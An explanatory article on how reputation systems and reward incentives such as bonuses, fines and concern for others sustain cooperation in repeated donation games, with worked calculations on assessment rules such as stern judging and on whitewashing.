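# Reputation systems and reward incentives as ways to make agents cooperate in repeated interactions

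## Social dilemmas and two ways to change an agent's incentives

A social dilemma is a situation in which each agent gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. An agent is anything that makes choices and can gain or lose by them, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Fishing fleets that share one stock of fish face a social dilemma, and machines can too. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of drones that ought to spread out over several locations. Each drone tries to save its own energy, so several head for the same position and the group fails to cover the rest.

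Biologists, economists and AI researchers have all looked for ways to make cooperation worthwhile for agents that care only about their own returns. One way is to change the reward for an act, for instance by paying agents to cooperate or fining them for refusing. Another is to leave the reward unchanged but record what each agent does, so that others can later treat it according to its past behavior. Seller ratings on online marketplaces are a familiar example of such a record.

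### The donation game

Most of the theory uses a very small model called the donation game, in which one agent may incur a cost c to give another agent a benefit b, where b is larger than c. The running example has b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose two agents, Ana and Ben, each decide at the same time whether to help the other. The first number in each cell is Ana's payoff and the second is Ben's.

| | Ben helps | Ben does not help |
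|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Ana does not help** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben helps, Ana gets 2 by helping and 3 by not helping. If Ben does not help, she gets −1 by helping and 0 by not helping. Helping always lowers her payoff by 1, and the benefit she receives depends only on Ben, so in a single meeting she does better by refusing whatever he does. Ben's position is the same. If both agents do what is best for themselves, they each get 0, when they could have had 2 each by helping. Mutual refusal is an equilibrium, meaning a set of strategies from which no agent gains by departing alone. Mutual help is not an equilibrium, because either agent could get 3 by refusing.

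The value of cooperation depends on the gap between the benefit b and the cost c. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (2026) includes simulations with b = 1 and c = 0.95, where mutual help leaves each side only 0.05 better off. At b = c, the joint gain disappears and helping only moves value from one agent to the other. A benefit three times the cost is fairly generous by comparison.

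*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on a prisoner's dilemma that gives each player 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both refuse. If only one cooperates, the one who refuses gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. This is a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, plus one point for each player that doesn't affect the choice because they get it whatever anyone does. Many models also let only one of the two agents choose in a given round. That agent is the donor and the other is the recipient, and the roles change from round to round. The donor still saves 1 by refusing.

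### What the agent is trying to maximise

The numbers in the table matter only if the agent is trying to maximise them. A reinforcement-learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error, is built to do this. After each step it receives a single number, called the reward signal, and it adjusts its behaviour to make the total over time as large as it can. In the donation game, the reward would be −1 when the agent helps and +3 when somebody helps the agent.

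"Over time" needs some care. Such a program usually maximises a discounted sum,

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0 the agent attends to the next reward and nothing else. With γ near 1 it will accept a loss now for a gain later. Researchers accordingly distinguish the reward of an act, which comes at once, from its value, which also takes in everything the agent can expect to receive afterwards. An act can have a poor reward and a high value, and reputation works through exactly that gap.

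A prompted language model, by contrast, typically receives no reward while it plays, and its weights do not change. Its incentive comes from an instruction instead. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, tell the model in their prompts that its objective is to "maximize your total points". The model only reads about these points, and they influence its behaviour less directly than a reward signal does in training, because their effect depends on how faithfully the model follows the instruction.

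Experiments with people generally use money as the payoff. Outside the laboratory, a payoff can be anything a person wants, and game theorists assume by convention that the payoffs include everything the player cares about. Tewolde and colleagues point out that their games would not be dilemmas without this convention. If Ana enjoys helping Ben so much that the pleasure outweighs her cost of 1, the table above misstates her payoffs, and she needs no further reason to help.

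### Paying or fining the act itself

An embedded reward incentive changes the reward that an act itself brings, through training or through payments during play. Suppose that somebody pays a bonus of 2 to whoever helps. The table becomes:

| | Ben helps | Ben does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana helps** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Ana does not help** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Ana now gets 4 for helping rather than 3 for refusing if Ben helps, and 1 rather than 0 if he does not, so helping is her best choice either way. Any bonus above 1 for helping, or any fine above 1 for refusing, would have the same effect. The bonus or fine applies as soon as an agent acts, so it works on agents who meet only once, and even if nobody else learns what they did.

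But someone must be able to see the act and adjust what the agent gets for it. For a learning program, the developer can do this by adding a term to the reward function. This costs no money, but the program then maximises something other than the original game's payoff. For agents already out in the world, someone has to pay the bonus. Giving two helpers 2 each costs the payer 4 a round, which is as much as their cooperation produces. Theorists often have an institution provide the incentives. For example, *Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) applies its model to a donation game with institutional incentives.

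The agents can also pay each other, which requires no outside money. In the contracts that Tewolde and colleagues study, the players agree on these payments, and the contract takes effect only if every player accepts it. If Ana and Ben agree that whoever refuses to help must pay the other 2, someone who refuses alone ends up with 1 instead of 3, less than the 2 that each gets when both help.

### Leaving the payoff alone and keeping a record

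A reputation system records agents' past behaviour and shows the record, or a score based on it, to those who deal with them later. For example, in the version of the game where only one agent chooses, Ana meets Ben and can help him by giving up 1 unit of her own payoff. In the next round, Ana needs help from Carla, who has never met her. Carla checks the record and helps only those who have helped others.

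If Ana helps Ben, she gets −1 and then +3, a total of 2. If she refuses, she gets 0 in both rounds. These payoffs all come from the original game, with no added reward for helping. Ana still loses by helping in the first round, and she gains in the next only because Carla chooses to help her. If there were no later round, or if Carla ignored the record, Ana would again do best by refusing. The next section covers how likely a later round has to be for Ana to do better by helping.

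A reputational incentive is the gain or loss that an agent expects from how others will respond to its record. It is called "meta-level" only because it lies outside the reward for the act. An agent that protects its reputation may have a second goal besides its reward, but it doesn't need one. It can care about its reputation purely as a means of maximising the same reward as before. In reinforcement learning terms, the reward for helping is still −1, but the record has raised the value of helping.

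Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026) design a learner on this basis in *The Reciprocity Gradient*. A donor in their game chooses how much to give, from nothing to the full amount. It loses c times that amount, the recipient gains b times that amount, and neither receives an extra reward for being well regarded. The recipient then sends a signal about the donor, which is added to the donor's record. Later partners read the record and give more or less generously, and only then does the act's influence reach the donor's own reward. Lin and colleagues call the difficulty of tracing rewards back along this path the "influence attribution problem". This difficulty is a disadvantage of the remedy, because a learner can see immediately which act earned a bonus, while a reputational gain comes late and depends on other agents' rules, which the learner may not know.

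The keeper of the record needs to find out what Ana did, link it to her and pass it on to Carla, but doesn't need money to pay Ana or access to her reward. Carla decides what to do with the information.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

If Ana's next partner had been Ben again, the record would have been unnecessary, since Ben would remember how she treated him. Direct reciprocity sustains cooperation because the same two agents meet again. Indirect reciprocity sustains it because third parties respond to an agent's reputation, as when Carla helps Ana because Ana helped Ben. According to *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity*, direct reciprocity relies on an individual's memory of a particular partner, while indirect reciprocity relies on the collective memory of a group, so no two individuals ever have to meet twice. Reputation can therefore support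 cooperation in much larger groups, where most encounters are between strangers.

In a village or an office, the effects of reputation are hard to separate from those of repeated meetings, because the people who hear about your behaviour are also people you will meet again. Researchers separate them by controlling who meets whom. In one version of their game, Lin and colleagues let each pair meet only once, so generosity can be rewarded only through reputation. In another, pairs meet repeatedly, so partners can also reward each other directly. Tewolde and colleagues keep the same players together in one condition, and in another they give each model a new partner every round, along with a history of that partner's earlier games.

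### The parts of a reputation system

Ana's treatment of Ben can affect how Carla treats Ana only if five conditions hold, and each can fail on its own. Ana needs an identity that lasts from one round to the next so that others can keep a record of her actions; Tewolde and colleagues use plain labels such as "Agent #10". Someone must observe what Ana did, someone must assess it, the assessment must reach Carla, and Carla must act on it.

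An assessment rule turns an observed act into a good or bad reputation. The simplest rule counts helping as good and refusing as bad. *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chiva Gil, 2026) describes another rule, Stern Judging, which also considers the partner's reputation. Under it, an agent earns a good reputation by helping a partner with a good reputation or refusing one with a bad reputation, and earns a bad reputation by doing the opposite. Ana could then refuse Ben and keep her good reputation if Ben had a bad one. Researchers also call an assessment rule a social norm, though some use the term more broadly. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* uses it for the assessment rule together with the action rule, which specifies how to treat agents of each reputation.

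Designs differ mainly in who assesses the agents and how the assessments spread. In Chiva Gil's basic model, a single central rule assigns every agent a public reputation. In Song and colleagues' model, each agent keeps its own score for every other agent, between −1 and 1, and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. Before acting, an agent combines its neighbours' scores with its own. Afterwards, it revises its partner's score using the pair's last two interactions. *Gossip Agents* (2026) moves further from the central model by having learning agents form different opinions from limited observations and pass them on through a network that changes over time. Tewolde and colleagues show each language model the raw history and let it judge, without computing a score.

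Response is the easiest part to forget because whoever builds the system doesn't really control it. When a reputation can only be good or bad, *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* lists four ways of acting on it: help everyone, help only those in good standing, help only those in bad standing, or help no one. If all of Ana's later partners help everyone, or all of them help no one, her record doesn't affect what she receives, so she should keep her 1. If they help only those in bad standing, she receives less by having a good reputation. Her record gives her a reason to help only to the extent that she can expect to meet partners who favour agents in good standing.

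### Mixtures, and agents with different owners

The two remedies can be combined. A developer might add 2 to Ana's reward in every round that she ends in good standing. Helping then gives her −1 + 2 = 1 in that same round, even if no later partner ever checks her reputation. Her score still comes from a reputation system, but the incentive is now part of her own reward function, so we can say that she has been built to want a good reputation. This added term is called an intrinsic reward.

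LR2, a method by Ren and colleagues that Song and colleagues use as a comparison, multiplies instead of adding:

total reward = [β + (1 − β)ξ] × r

Here r is the reward from the game, ξ is the average score that the agent's neighbours give it, and β sets how much of the reward is independent of reputation. With β = 0.5, the setting that Song and colleagues use, a benefit of 3 stays at 3 for an agent with the best score of 1, falls to 1.5 at a score of 0, and falls to 0 at −1. The same factor shrinks losses, so the cost of helping also falls to 0 for an agent with the worst score, which a designer may not want. Song and colleagues object that methods of this kind are sensitive to the chosen reward function and need a careful balance between the game's own reward and the added part. Their own agents learn from the game's rewards alone.

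The choice of remedy matters most when the agents belong to different owners. A company can rewrite the reward function of its own agents, but not of a competitor's. Tewolde and colleagues similarly point out that prompting or fine-tuning language models to be more cooperative relies on users and providers who are willing to do it. Chiva Gil argues that a reputation system avoids this problem by broadcasting public information "instead of requiring control over an agent's reward". Each agent is free to use that information if doing so gives it an advantage, and cooperation becomes a strategic choice for agents that remain self-interested.

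The argument is sound but limited, and it is a stronger objection to changes made in training than to payments. A marketplace can fine bad sellers without access to their reward functions, and a contract between two agents needs only their consent and something they can transfer. A reputation system also involves some control. In Chiva Gil's basic model, somebody still runs the central rule that decides who is good and who is bad, and he lists decentralising it among his next steps. An owner who joins such a system keeps full control of the agent's reward but has to accept somebody else's judgement of what the agent did.

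## Why reputation works when agents keep taking part

Whether Ana does better by helping depends on how likely a later round is and how likely her partner in that round is to check the record. A short calculation shows how high these probabilities have to be.

### The basic condition

Suppose that in each round every agent acts once as a donor and once as a recipient, with random partners from a large population. An agent that refuses to help a partner in good standing falls into bad standing until it next helps someone. When one agent, Ana, is the recipient, her donor sees her reputation with probability q. The donor refuses to help if it sees a bad reputation and treats her as good if it sees nothing. After each round, Ana takes part in another with probability δ, the continuation probability.

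Now let Ana refuse a good partner once and then go back to helping. She saves c immediately. If there is a next round, her donor sees the bad reputation with probability q and refuses, so she misses out on b. Her own help in that round restores her standing, and nothing changes after that. The refusal saves her c and costs her δqb on average, so helping pays when

δqb ≥ c.

With b = 3, c = 1 and q = 0.8, δ must be at least 1/(0.8 × 3), or about 0.42. With q = 0.4 it must be at least 0.83. An agent with continuation probability δ plays 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, which makes the requirement easier to picture:

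| Chance that a partner sees the reputation (q) | Lowest δ at which helping pays | Average number of rounds at that δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.83 | 6 |
| 0.35 | 0.95 | 21 |

If q is below 1/3, no δ is high enough, because even if another round is certain, Ana expects to lose less than the 1 she saved.

Keeping offenders in bad standing for longer doesn't let a community sustain cooperation at a lower δ. However long bad standing lasts, an agent that refuses in every round saves c each time and loses qb in every round after the first. Over its whole stay it saves c/(1 − δ) and loses δqb/(1 − δ), so the loss is at least as large as the saving only if δqb ≥ c, the same condition as before. When that condition holds, a single round of bad standing is enough to deter refusal, and the community can forgive offenders quickly.

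The threshold would be lower if donors punished bad partners as well as refusing to help them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* includes a version in which a donor can give up α to take β away from the recipient. If donors do this to every bad partner, someone with a good reputation avoids losing β as well as receiving b, and the condition becomes δq(b + β) ≥ c. With β = 3 and q = 0.4, the lowest δ falls from 0.83 to 0.42. But punishing lowers the donor's own payoff by α, so the assessment rule also has to give a bad reputation to donors who don't punish bad partners.

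The basic condition assumes that every part of the reputation system works promptly and without mistakes, and that the stakes stay the same. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, an agent loses 2.16 from a bad reputation, which is more than enough reason to give up 1 to help someone. But if one unusually large favour would require her to give up 3, she does better to refuse it and accept the bad reputation, even after a long and spotless record.

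Observers must also be able to notice when someone fails to help. Bhui, Chudek and Henrich note in *How Exploitation Launched Human Cooperation* that in the usual models a reputation worsens through inaction. Observers therefore have to agree that Ana had a chance to help and didn't take it. If they can't tell, helping can still improve her reputation, but refusing can't damage it.

### Old partners and strangers

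Textbooks usually give separate conditions for direct and indirect reciprocity. Nowak, in *Five rules for the evolution of cooperation* (2006), derives the one for direct reciprocity by comparing tit-for-tat, which helps in the first round and then copies the partner's last move, with never helping. If w is the chance that the same two agents meet again, two tit-for-tat players help each other for 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, and each earns (b − c)/(1 − w). An agent that never helps gets b from a tit-for-tat player once, then nothing. Tit-for-tat does better when w > c/b, which is one third in the running example.

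For indirect reciprocity, the condition is q > c/b, where q is the share of partners who know an agent's reputation. Among helpers, an agent that helps earns b − c per round. An agent that never helps earns (1 − q)b, because only partners who don't know its reputation help it, so it earns less when qb > c. This condition doesn't include δ because the agent that never helps has a bad reputation from the start. In the round-by-round version, it gets a bad reputation only after its first refusal and loses help only in later rounds, so the condition becomes δq ≥ c/b. If everyone knows every reputation, q = 1 and this has the same form as Nowak's condition for direct reciprocity, with δ in place of w.

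The difference between δ and w matters a great deal in large groups, where Ana may take part many times before she meets Ben again. Suppose that Ben answers a refusal by refusing Ana the next time he is her donor. If he is her donor in any given round with probability m, the chance that this happens before she drops out is

w = δm / (1 − δ(1 − m)).

In a population of 11, m is 1/10. With δ = 5/6 (the 0.83 from the table), w is exactly one third, so Ben's memory alone is just enough to make helping him worthwhile, and is as effective as a reputation that 40% of partners see. In a population of 101, w is below 5% and personal memory alone no longer makes helping worthwhile, but the condition for reputation to work is unchanged.

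Phelps (2016), in *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Dynamics of Cooperation in Small Groups*, modelled groups in which agents could use direct reciprocity, based on personal experience, or indirect reciprocity, based on reputation. He found that both kinds coexist in groups of intermediate size. He also points out that an agent has little reason to build a reputation in a population where everyone relies on personal experience.

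### A known last round

The calculations so far assume that nobody knows when the game will end. Suppose instead that everyone knows it will stop after round ten. In round ten, a good reputation can no longer bring future help, so everybody refuses to give. In round nine, Ana knows that her next donor will refuse her whatever her record, so she refuses too. The same reasoning applies to round eight, and so on back to round one. Cooperation would fail in the same way in a game of a thousand rounds, provided that everyone knows the number and expects everyone else to reason like this.

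The unravelling depends on everyone stopping at the same time. If Ana alone leaves after round ten while the others carry on, she will refuse to help in round ten, her last. In round nine she still does better by helping, because her donor in round ten has a record to protect and will refuse her only if she is in bad standing. Cooperation can survive the loss of one act of help per departure.

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) found another way that cooperation can arise between two players who share a last round. They wanted to explain why people in experiments cooperate at least some of the time when theory predicts they never will. On their scale, each player gets 1 if both help and 0 if both refuse. In the running example, a player who refuses a helper then gets 1.5, and the helper gets −0.5.

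Suppose Ben thinks there is a small probability p that Ana can only play tit-for-tat. In fact, she is free to choose and cares only about her total payoff. If she refuses to help after Ben has helped, she shows that she isn't committed to tit-for-tat. From then on, both know that the usual unravelling applies, and they get 0 in every remaining round. She can gain at most 1.5 by refusing.

If Ana keeps playing tit-for-tat, Ben can't rule out that she is committed to it. With n rounds left, he can expect at least pn − 0.5 by helping until she refuses and then never helping again. This grows with n, so in a long game he wants to keep cooperation going. Ana's total stays within 2 of his if she plays tit-for-tat throughout, so with many rounds left she expects more than 1.5 by keeping up the pretence.

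Kreps and colleagues prove that, with the running example's payoffs, she plays exactly like a committed player as long as more than 5/p + 2 rounds remain, which is 52 rounds at p = 0.1. The number of rounds in which anyone refuses has an upper limit that depends on p and the payoffs but doesn't grow with the length of the game. A game of 1,000 rounds can therefore be cooperative until near the end. They add that their bounds are loose, so the uncooperative stretch may be much shorter.

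Here, "reputation" means the probability that Ben assigns to Ana's being committed, whereas in the donation-game models it means a label that she earns with each act. Cooperation survives even if Ben knows that Ana isn't committed, as long as she isn't sure that he knows. She keeps behaving as if she were committed, and he pretends to believe it because he gains from it too.

But the kind of doubt matters. In a second model, each player thinks the other may enjoy mutual cooperation. Long-run cooperation is then possible, but only if both players have this doubt, and equilibria without long-run cooperation still exist. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, later tested the general idea behind the tit-for-tat argument in the laboratory and concluded that the reputation model predicts behaviour well.

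Uncertainty about the length of the game can also make cooperation possible. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that this works even when the number of rounds is almost common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

### Enforcement by a whole community

*Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) shows that any mutually beneficial outcome can be an equilibrium even when agents keep changing partners. The result holds when each agent carries a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and the community revises the labels systematically. Economists call results of this kind folk theorems.

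The theorem only shows what is possible. It also allows an arrangement in which some agents must help every time and others only every second time, since everyone still does better than with no help at all. It therefore doesn't identify the fair arrangement or the most productive one. But it shows that a well-designed label can replace a long relationship between two particular agents.

Communities can sustain cooperation without reputation labels, though not very well. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, describe contagion strategies, in which one refusal to cooperate sets off others. After Ana refuses Ben, he starts refusing everyone he meets, his partners do the same, and eventually Ana's own partners refuse her.

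If agents meet in pairs, the number of refusers can at most double each round. In a population of 1,000, no more than 32 agents are refusing after five rounds, and Ana will probably not have met one whose refusal she didn't trigger herself. The threat is so distant that it deters her only if δ is close to 1. A single honest mistake also starts the same collapse. With a visible label, the next donor can respond immediately, and only Ana loses.

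### Judging those who deal with bad partners

The basic condition concerns how Ana treats good partners. Some agents also have to refuse to cooperate with bad partners, or a bad reputation would have no consequences. The four assessment rules below are the same for meetings with good partners, but differ in how meeting a bad partner affects an agent's reputation.

| What the donor does | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
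|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps a good partner | good | good | good | good |
| Refuses a good partner | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helps a bad partner | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refuses a bad partner | bad | good | good | bad |

Image scoring rates agents only on whether they help or refuse. In the original version, as Phelps describes it, each agent has a running score that goes up by one when it helps and down by one when it refuses. Donors help partners whose score is positive. The table shows a simpler version that counts only each agent's last act.

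Suppose Ben has refused a good partner and Ana now meets him. She ought to refuse him, so that his bad reputation hurts him. But image scoring treats her refusal the same as his, so she gets a bad reputation too. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, that lowers her future payoff by 2.16, while helping Ben lowers her current payoff by only 1, so she does better to help him. The same is true of every other donor. If they all help him, Ben's bad reputation doesn't hurt him, and he had no reason to help anyone in the first place. Image scoring therefore undermines itself, because the inequality that makes agents help good partners also makes them help bad ones.

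Things go wrong even if agents stubbornly refuse bad partners anyway. Imagine that everybody sees every reputation, but a small fraction μ of acts lead to the wrong one. An agent ends the round in good standing if its partner was good and there was no error, or if its partner was bad and there was an error. If h is the share of agents in good standing, it settles where

h = h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ,

and the only solution is h = 1/2. Half the population ends up in bad standing however rare the errors are. Rarer errors just delay it: with μ at 1%, the share in good standing takes about 34 rounds to fall from 100% to 75%. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* credits Leimar and Hammerstein, and Panchanathan and Boyd, with showing that image scoring can't stabilise cooperation once agents make errors.

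Simple standing and stern judging avoid both problems because an agent can refuse to help a partner in bad standing without losing its own good standing. Ana prefers to turn Ben away because she saves c. Errors no longer spread, because an agent can stay in good standing whichever partner it meets. The share of agents in good standing is 1 − μ, or 99% if 1% of judgements are wrong.

Villagers on Yasawa, a Fijian island, seem to follow a similar principle, according to Bhui and colleagues. The community normally investigates crop theft, but ignores it if the victim is known for not contributing to village work. The theft serves as a punishment that benefits the thief, so nobody has to give anything up to carry it out.

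Under shunning, an agent who meets a bad partner loses her good reputation whatever she does. Ana can't save her standing by helping Ben, so she refuses and keeps the 1 she would have given up to help him. Shunning is stable, unlike image scoring, because agents want to refuse bad partners. But reputations follow the same equation as before, so half the population again ends up in bad standing. Half of all requests for help then fail, mostly because of bad luck with partners.

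Simple standing and stern judging differ only in how they judge someone who helps a partner with a bad reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006), in *Stern-Judging*, simulated selection both within and between groups and found that stern judging emerged. They attribute its success to its lack of ambiguity, since every encounter has one right act and doing it once restores a bad reputation.

That clarity is a drawback when donors can't always see their partner's reputation. With q = 0.8, Ana can't see it a fifth of the time, and then she helps by default. If her partner had a bad reputation, stern judging gives her one too for an innocent mistake, while simple standing lets her keep her good one. A designer who wants stern judging would also need to record what the donor knew.

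### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa searched this space of rules systematically. They let the judgement depend on the donor's standing, the recipient's standing and the act, which gives eight cases and 2⁸ = 256 possible assessment rules. A donor also has to decide what to do for each of the four combinations of its own standing and the recipient's, which gives 2⁴ = 16 action rules. Of the 4,096 pairs of assessment and action rules, they identified eight, now known as the leading eight, that produce nearly full cooperation when errors are rare and that no small group can gain by abandoning.

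*Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* sets out what the eight have in common:

- Agents in good standing help each other and stay in good standing.
- Refusing a good partner leads to bad standing.
- An agent in good standing can refuse a bad partner without losing its standing.
- An agent in bad standing can recover by helping a good partner.

A rule can assign either a good or a bad reputation in the three remaining cases, which are when a good agent helps a bad one, when a bad agent helps a bad one, and when a bad agent refuses to help a bad one. These choices give eight possible rules, including simple standing and stern judging. Image scoring and shunning are not among the eight, because under both a good agent loses its good reputation by refusing to help a bad one.

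The same work gives a test for any rule of this type, including rules in which judgements are partly random. For each combination of standings, the test takes the chance of ending up in good standing after helping, subtracts the chance after refusing, and multiplies the difference by the long-run value of a good reputation. The result must be greater than c wherever the rule calls for help and less than c wherever it calls for refusal.

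For simple standing and stern judging, the value of a good reputation is exactly b if everyone sees every reputation and play never ends. Agents in this model are equally likely to be donor or recipient in each game, so on average an agent is a recipient once between two turns as donor, and a good reputation brings it b then. This matches the basic condition with δ and q both set to 1.

Image scoring fails the test because helping improves an agent's reputation by the same amount whether the partner is good or bad, so that amount can't be above c for good partners and below c for bad ones.

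When errors are rare, the leading eight are stable whenever b > c. The only other fixed rules that achieve full cooperation, the secondary sixteen, need b > 2c. Under these rules, an agent in bad standing refuses to help its next good partner and still regains its standing. It loses b through its bad reputation but saves c by not having to make amends, so its net loss is only b − c, which must exceed c. Few people would think of designing such rules, but they would also work with b = 3 and c = 1.

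Larger errors raise the bar. Stern judging remains stable only if

b/c > 1 / [(1 − ε)(1 − e)(1 − 2μ)],

where ε is the chance that observers mistake a refusal for help, e is the chance that an agent means to help and fails, and μ is the chance that the final judgement comes out reversed. If all three are 5%, b must be at least 1.23 times c. At 20% the ratio is 2.6, which the running example still meets, and at 25% it is 3.6, which it doesn't. Reversed judgements do the most damage, because each one takes a good reputation from an agent that deserves it and may also give one to an agent that doesn't.

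### When observers judge for themselves

All of these results assume that everyone has the same opinion of Ana. *Reputation structure in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* notes that many theoretical models make this assumption, although in ordinary life people form their own views of one another. When each observer keeps a private record, an error is worse than a public one, even though it affects only one observer's opinion at first.

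Suppose Carla and Dan both apply stern judging, but Dan has misread one of Ben's acts, so Carla thinks Ben is good and Dan thinks he is bad. Ana then helps Ben. Carla approves, but Dan disapproves because Ana has helped a bad agent. They both saw Ana's act correctly and applied the same rule, yet they now disagree about her as well. They will also disagree about the next donor, whether that donor helps Ana or refuses.

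The size of the effect can be worked out. Let d be the chance that two observers disagree about an agent. Under stern judging, they disagree about a donor whenever they disagree about the recipient, apart from new errors. If each observer independently gets a small fraction μ of judgements wrong, the chance that exactly one of them errs is s = 2μ(1 − μ), and d settles where

d = d(1 − s) + (1 − d)s.

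The solution is again one half, so two observers agree no more often than if they had tossed coins. At a 1% error rate, they disagree on a quarter of agents after 17 rounds.

Ana's incentive to help shrinks as observers disagree more. If she helps a partner she thinks is good, the observers who share her opinion approve and the rest disapprove. Helping therefore raises her chance of a good reputation by only 1 − 2d, and the basic condition becomes δqb(1 − 2d) ≥ c. Even if δ and q both equal 1, she stops helping once observers disagree about more than a third of agents.

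In 2018, Hilbe and colleagues examined the leading eight norms under private and noisy judgement. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* summarises this line of work as finding that the norms sustain cooperation less effectively under these conditions, because early disagreements multiply through later judgements.

Some of the eight rules cope better with disagreement than others. Suppose Carla and Dan apply simple standing, and Ana helps Ben, whom they disagree about. Both approve of Ana because helping is always good under that rule, so their disagreement doesn't spread to her. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* compares how fast the eight rules recover from a single disagreement and finds that the speed depends mainly on how a rule judges a good agent that helps a bad one. Stern judging treats such help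 as bad, which is useful when everyone shares one record but harmful when agents keep separate ones.

### New names and newcomers

If Ana can return under a new name, she can refuse a good partner, save c and start the next round without a bad record. This is called whitewashing. Whether she gains from it depends on how the community treats newcomers.

Suppose first that everyone trusts newcomers and that a new name costs k. Ana needs the new name only if there is another round, so whitewashing costs her δk on average. To deter her, δk must be at least c. With c = 1, k must be at least 1.11 if δ is 0.9 and at least 2 if δ is 0.5. She can also keep her old name and accept a bad reputation for a round, which loses her qb in that round. She will choose whichever option loses her less, so raising k above qb, which is 2.4 when q = 0.8, does nothing more to deter her.

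If agents can easily take new names, the community can distrust newcomers instead. Donors refuse to help anyone with a blank record, and a newcomer earns good standing by helping others. A new name is then no better than one with a bad record, so Ana gains nothing by whitewashing. But donors can't tell an honest newcomer from a whitewasher, so both go without help in their first round.

With each refusal of this kind, the newcomer loses 3 and the donor keeps 1, a joint loss of 2. This matters more when turnover is high. In a population of constant size, a share 1 − δ of agents are new in any round, which is one in ten when δ is 0.9 and half when δ is 0.5.

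Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied arrangements in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players, which discourages whitewashing. They prove that no equilibrium can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues does in large populations of randomly matched agents that have finite lives, can change identity and occasionally make mistakes. Honest newcomers lose out because names are easy to replace, and the community can't avoid that loss by choosing a better equilibrium.

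A system can charge more for names, but an entry fee keeps out honest agents that would gain less than the fee by taking part. These may include agents that expect to trade only once or twice. Distrusting newcomers is also hard in practice, because a donor in the basic model who can't see a recipient's reputation assumes it is good. Donors would have to distinguish a name with no history from one whose history they failed to look up. Otherwise they would trust every whitewasher, an agent that ditches a bad reputation by taking a new name. Cheap names also let one party run several Sybil identities at once and have them vouch for each other.

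### Where cooperation can still fail

If nobody else ever helps, a good reputation brings Ana nothing, so she has no reason to help either. Nobody helping is therefore also an equilibrium, whatever the assessment rule and the values of b, δ and q. Meeting the basic condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

Universal refusal gives way to cooperation only if many agents start acting on reputations at once. If a share x of Ana's later partners act on reputations and the rest refuse everyone, Ana does at least as well by helping as by refusing when δqbx ≥ c. With δ = 0.9 and q = 0.8, x has to be at least 46%. Agents that learn by trial and error must also find the cooperative equilibrium, and several standard learning methods that Lin and colleagues tested ended up treating every partner alike.

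Reputations can also erode over time, at least when they consist of a belief about what kind of agent someone is, as in the model of Kreps and colleagues. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) studied long relationships under imperfect monitoring, where partners see only noisy signals of what an agent does. If partners believe an agent is committed, it can occasionally break the commitment and they will attribute the bad signals to noise. But these lapses make bad signals slightly more frequent than they would be with a committed agent. Partners who watch for long enough notice the difference and conclude that the agent was never committed.

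A good or bad label that depends on the latest act doesn't fade in this way, because each act renews it and nobody draws conclusions about character. A reputation based on belief lasts only if something keeps observers uncertain about the agent's character, such as the possibility that a new owner has taken over the name.

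## How incentives placed in the reward work

Under a reputation system, there is always an equilibrium in which nobody helps. An incentive in the reward can remove that equilibrium by making an agent better off helping, whatever the others do. The incentive can come from a designer who sets a bonus or fine, a developer who builds concern for others into the agent, or the agents themselves, who can pay each other as they go or under a contract.

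### Bonuses and fines set by a designer

A bonus or fine larger than c makes helping dominant, meaning it is Ana's best act whatever her partner does. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) mention K-implementation, the amount a third party must spend to make a chosen outcome dominant. In the donation game, bonuses for two helpers total at least 2c a round. If b is less than 2c, the third party spends more than the 2(b − c) that the helpers' cooperation produces.

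A fine costs the designer nothing as long as everyone helps, but it must be larger when some acts go unobserved. If the designer observes only a share q of acts, the fine must be at least c/q, which is 5 when q is 0.2. Reputation can't sustain cooperation at that q in the running example, whereas a designer can raise the fine up to the most that the agents can lose.

Errors also raise the necessary fine. If the designer sees every act but misreads one in ten, in either direction, the fine must be at least 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25. An agent that always helps loses an average of 0.125 a round to mistaken fines.

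### Concern for others as part of the reward

A developer can instead give the agent an intrinsic reward that depends on how others fare. One version uses social value orientation, a term from psychology for how much weight a person puts on other people's payoffs. In its simplest form the weight is an angle θ:

reward = cos θ × own payoff + sin θ × partner's payoff

At θ = 0° the agent is selfish, and at θ = 45° it cares equally about both payoffs. Helping lowers Ana's payoff by c and raises Ben's by b, so she helps when tan θ ≥ c/b. In the running example θ must be at least about 18°, where she cares about Ben's payoff a third as much as her own.

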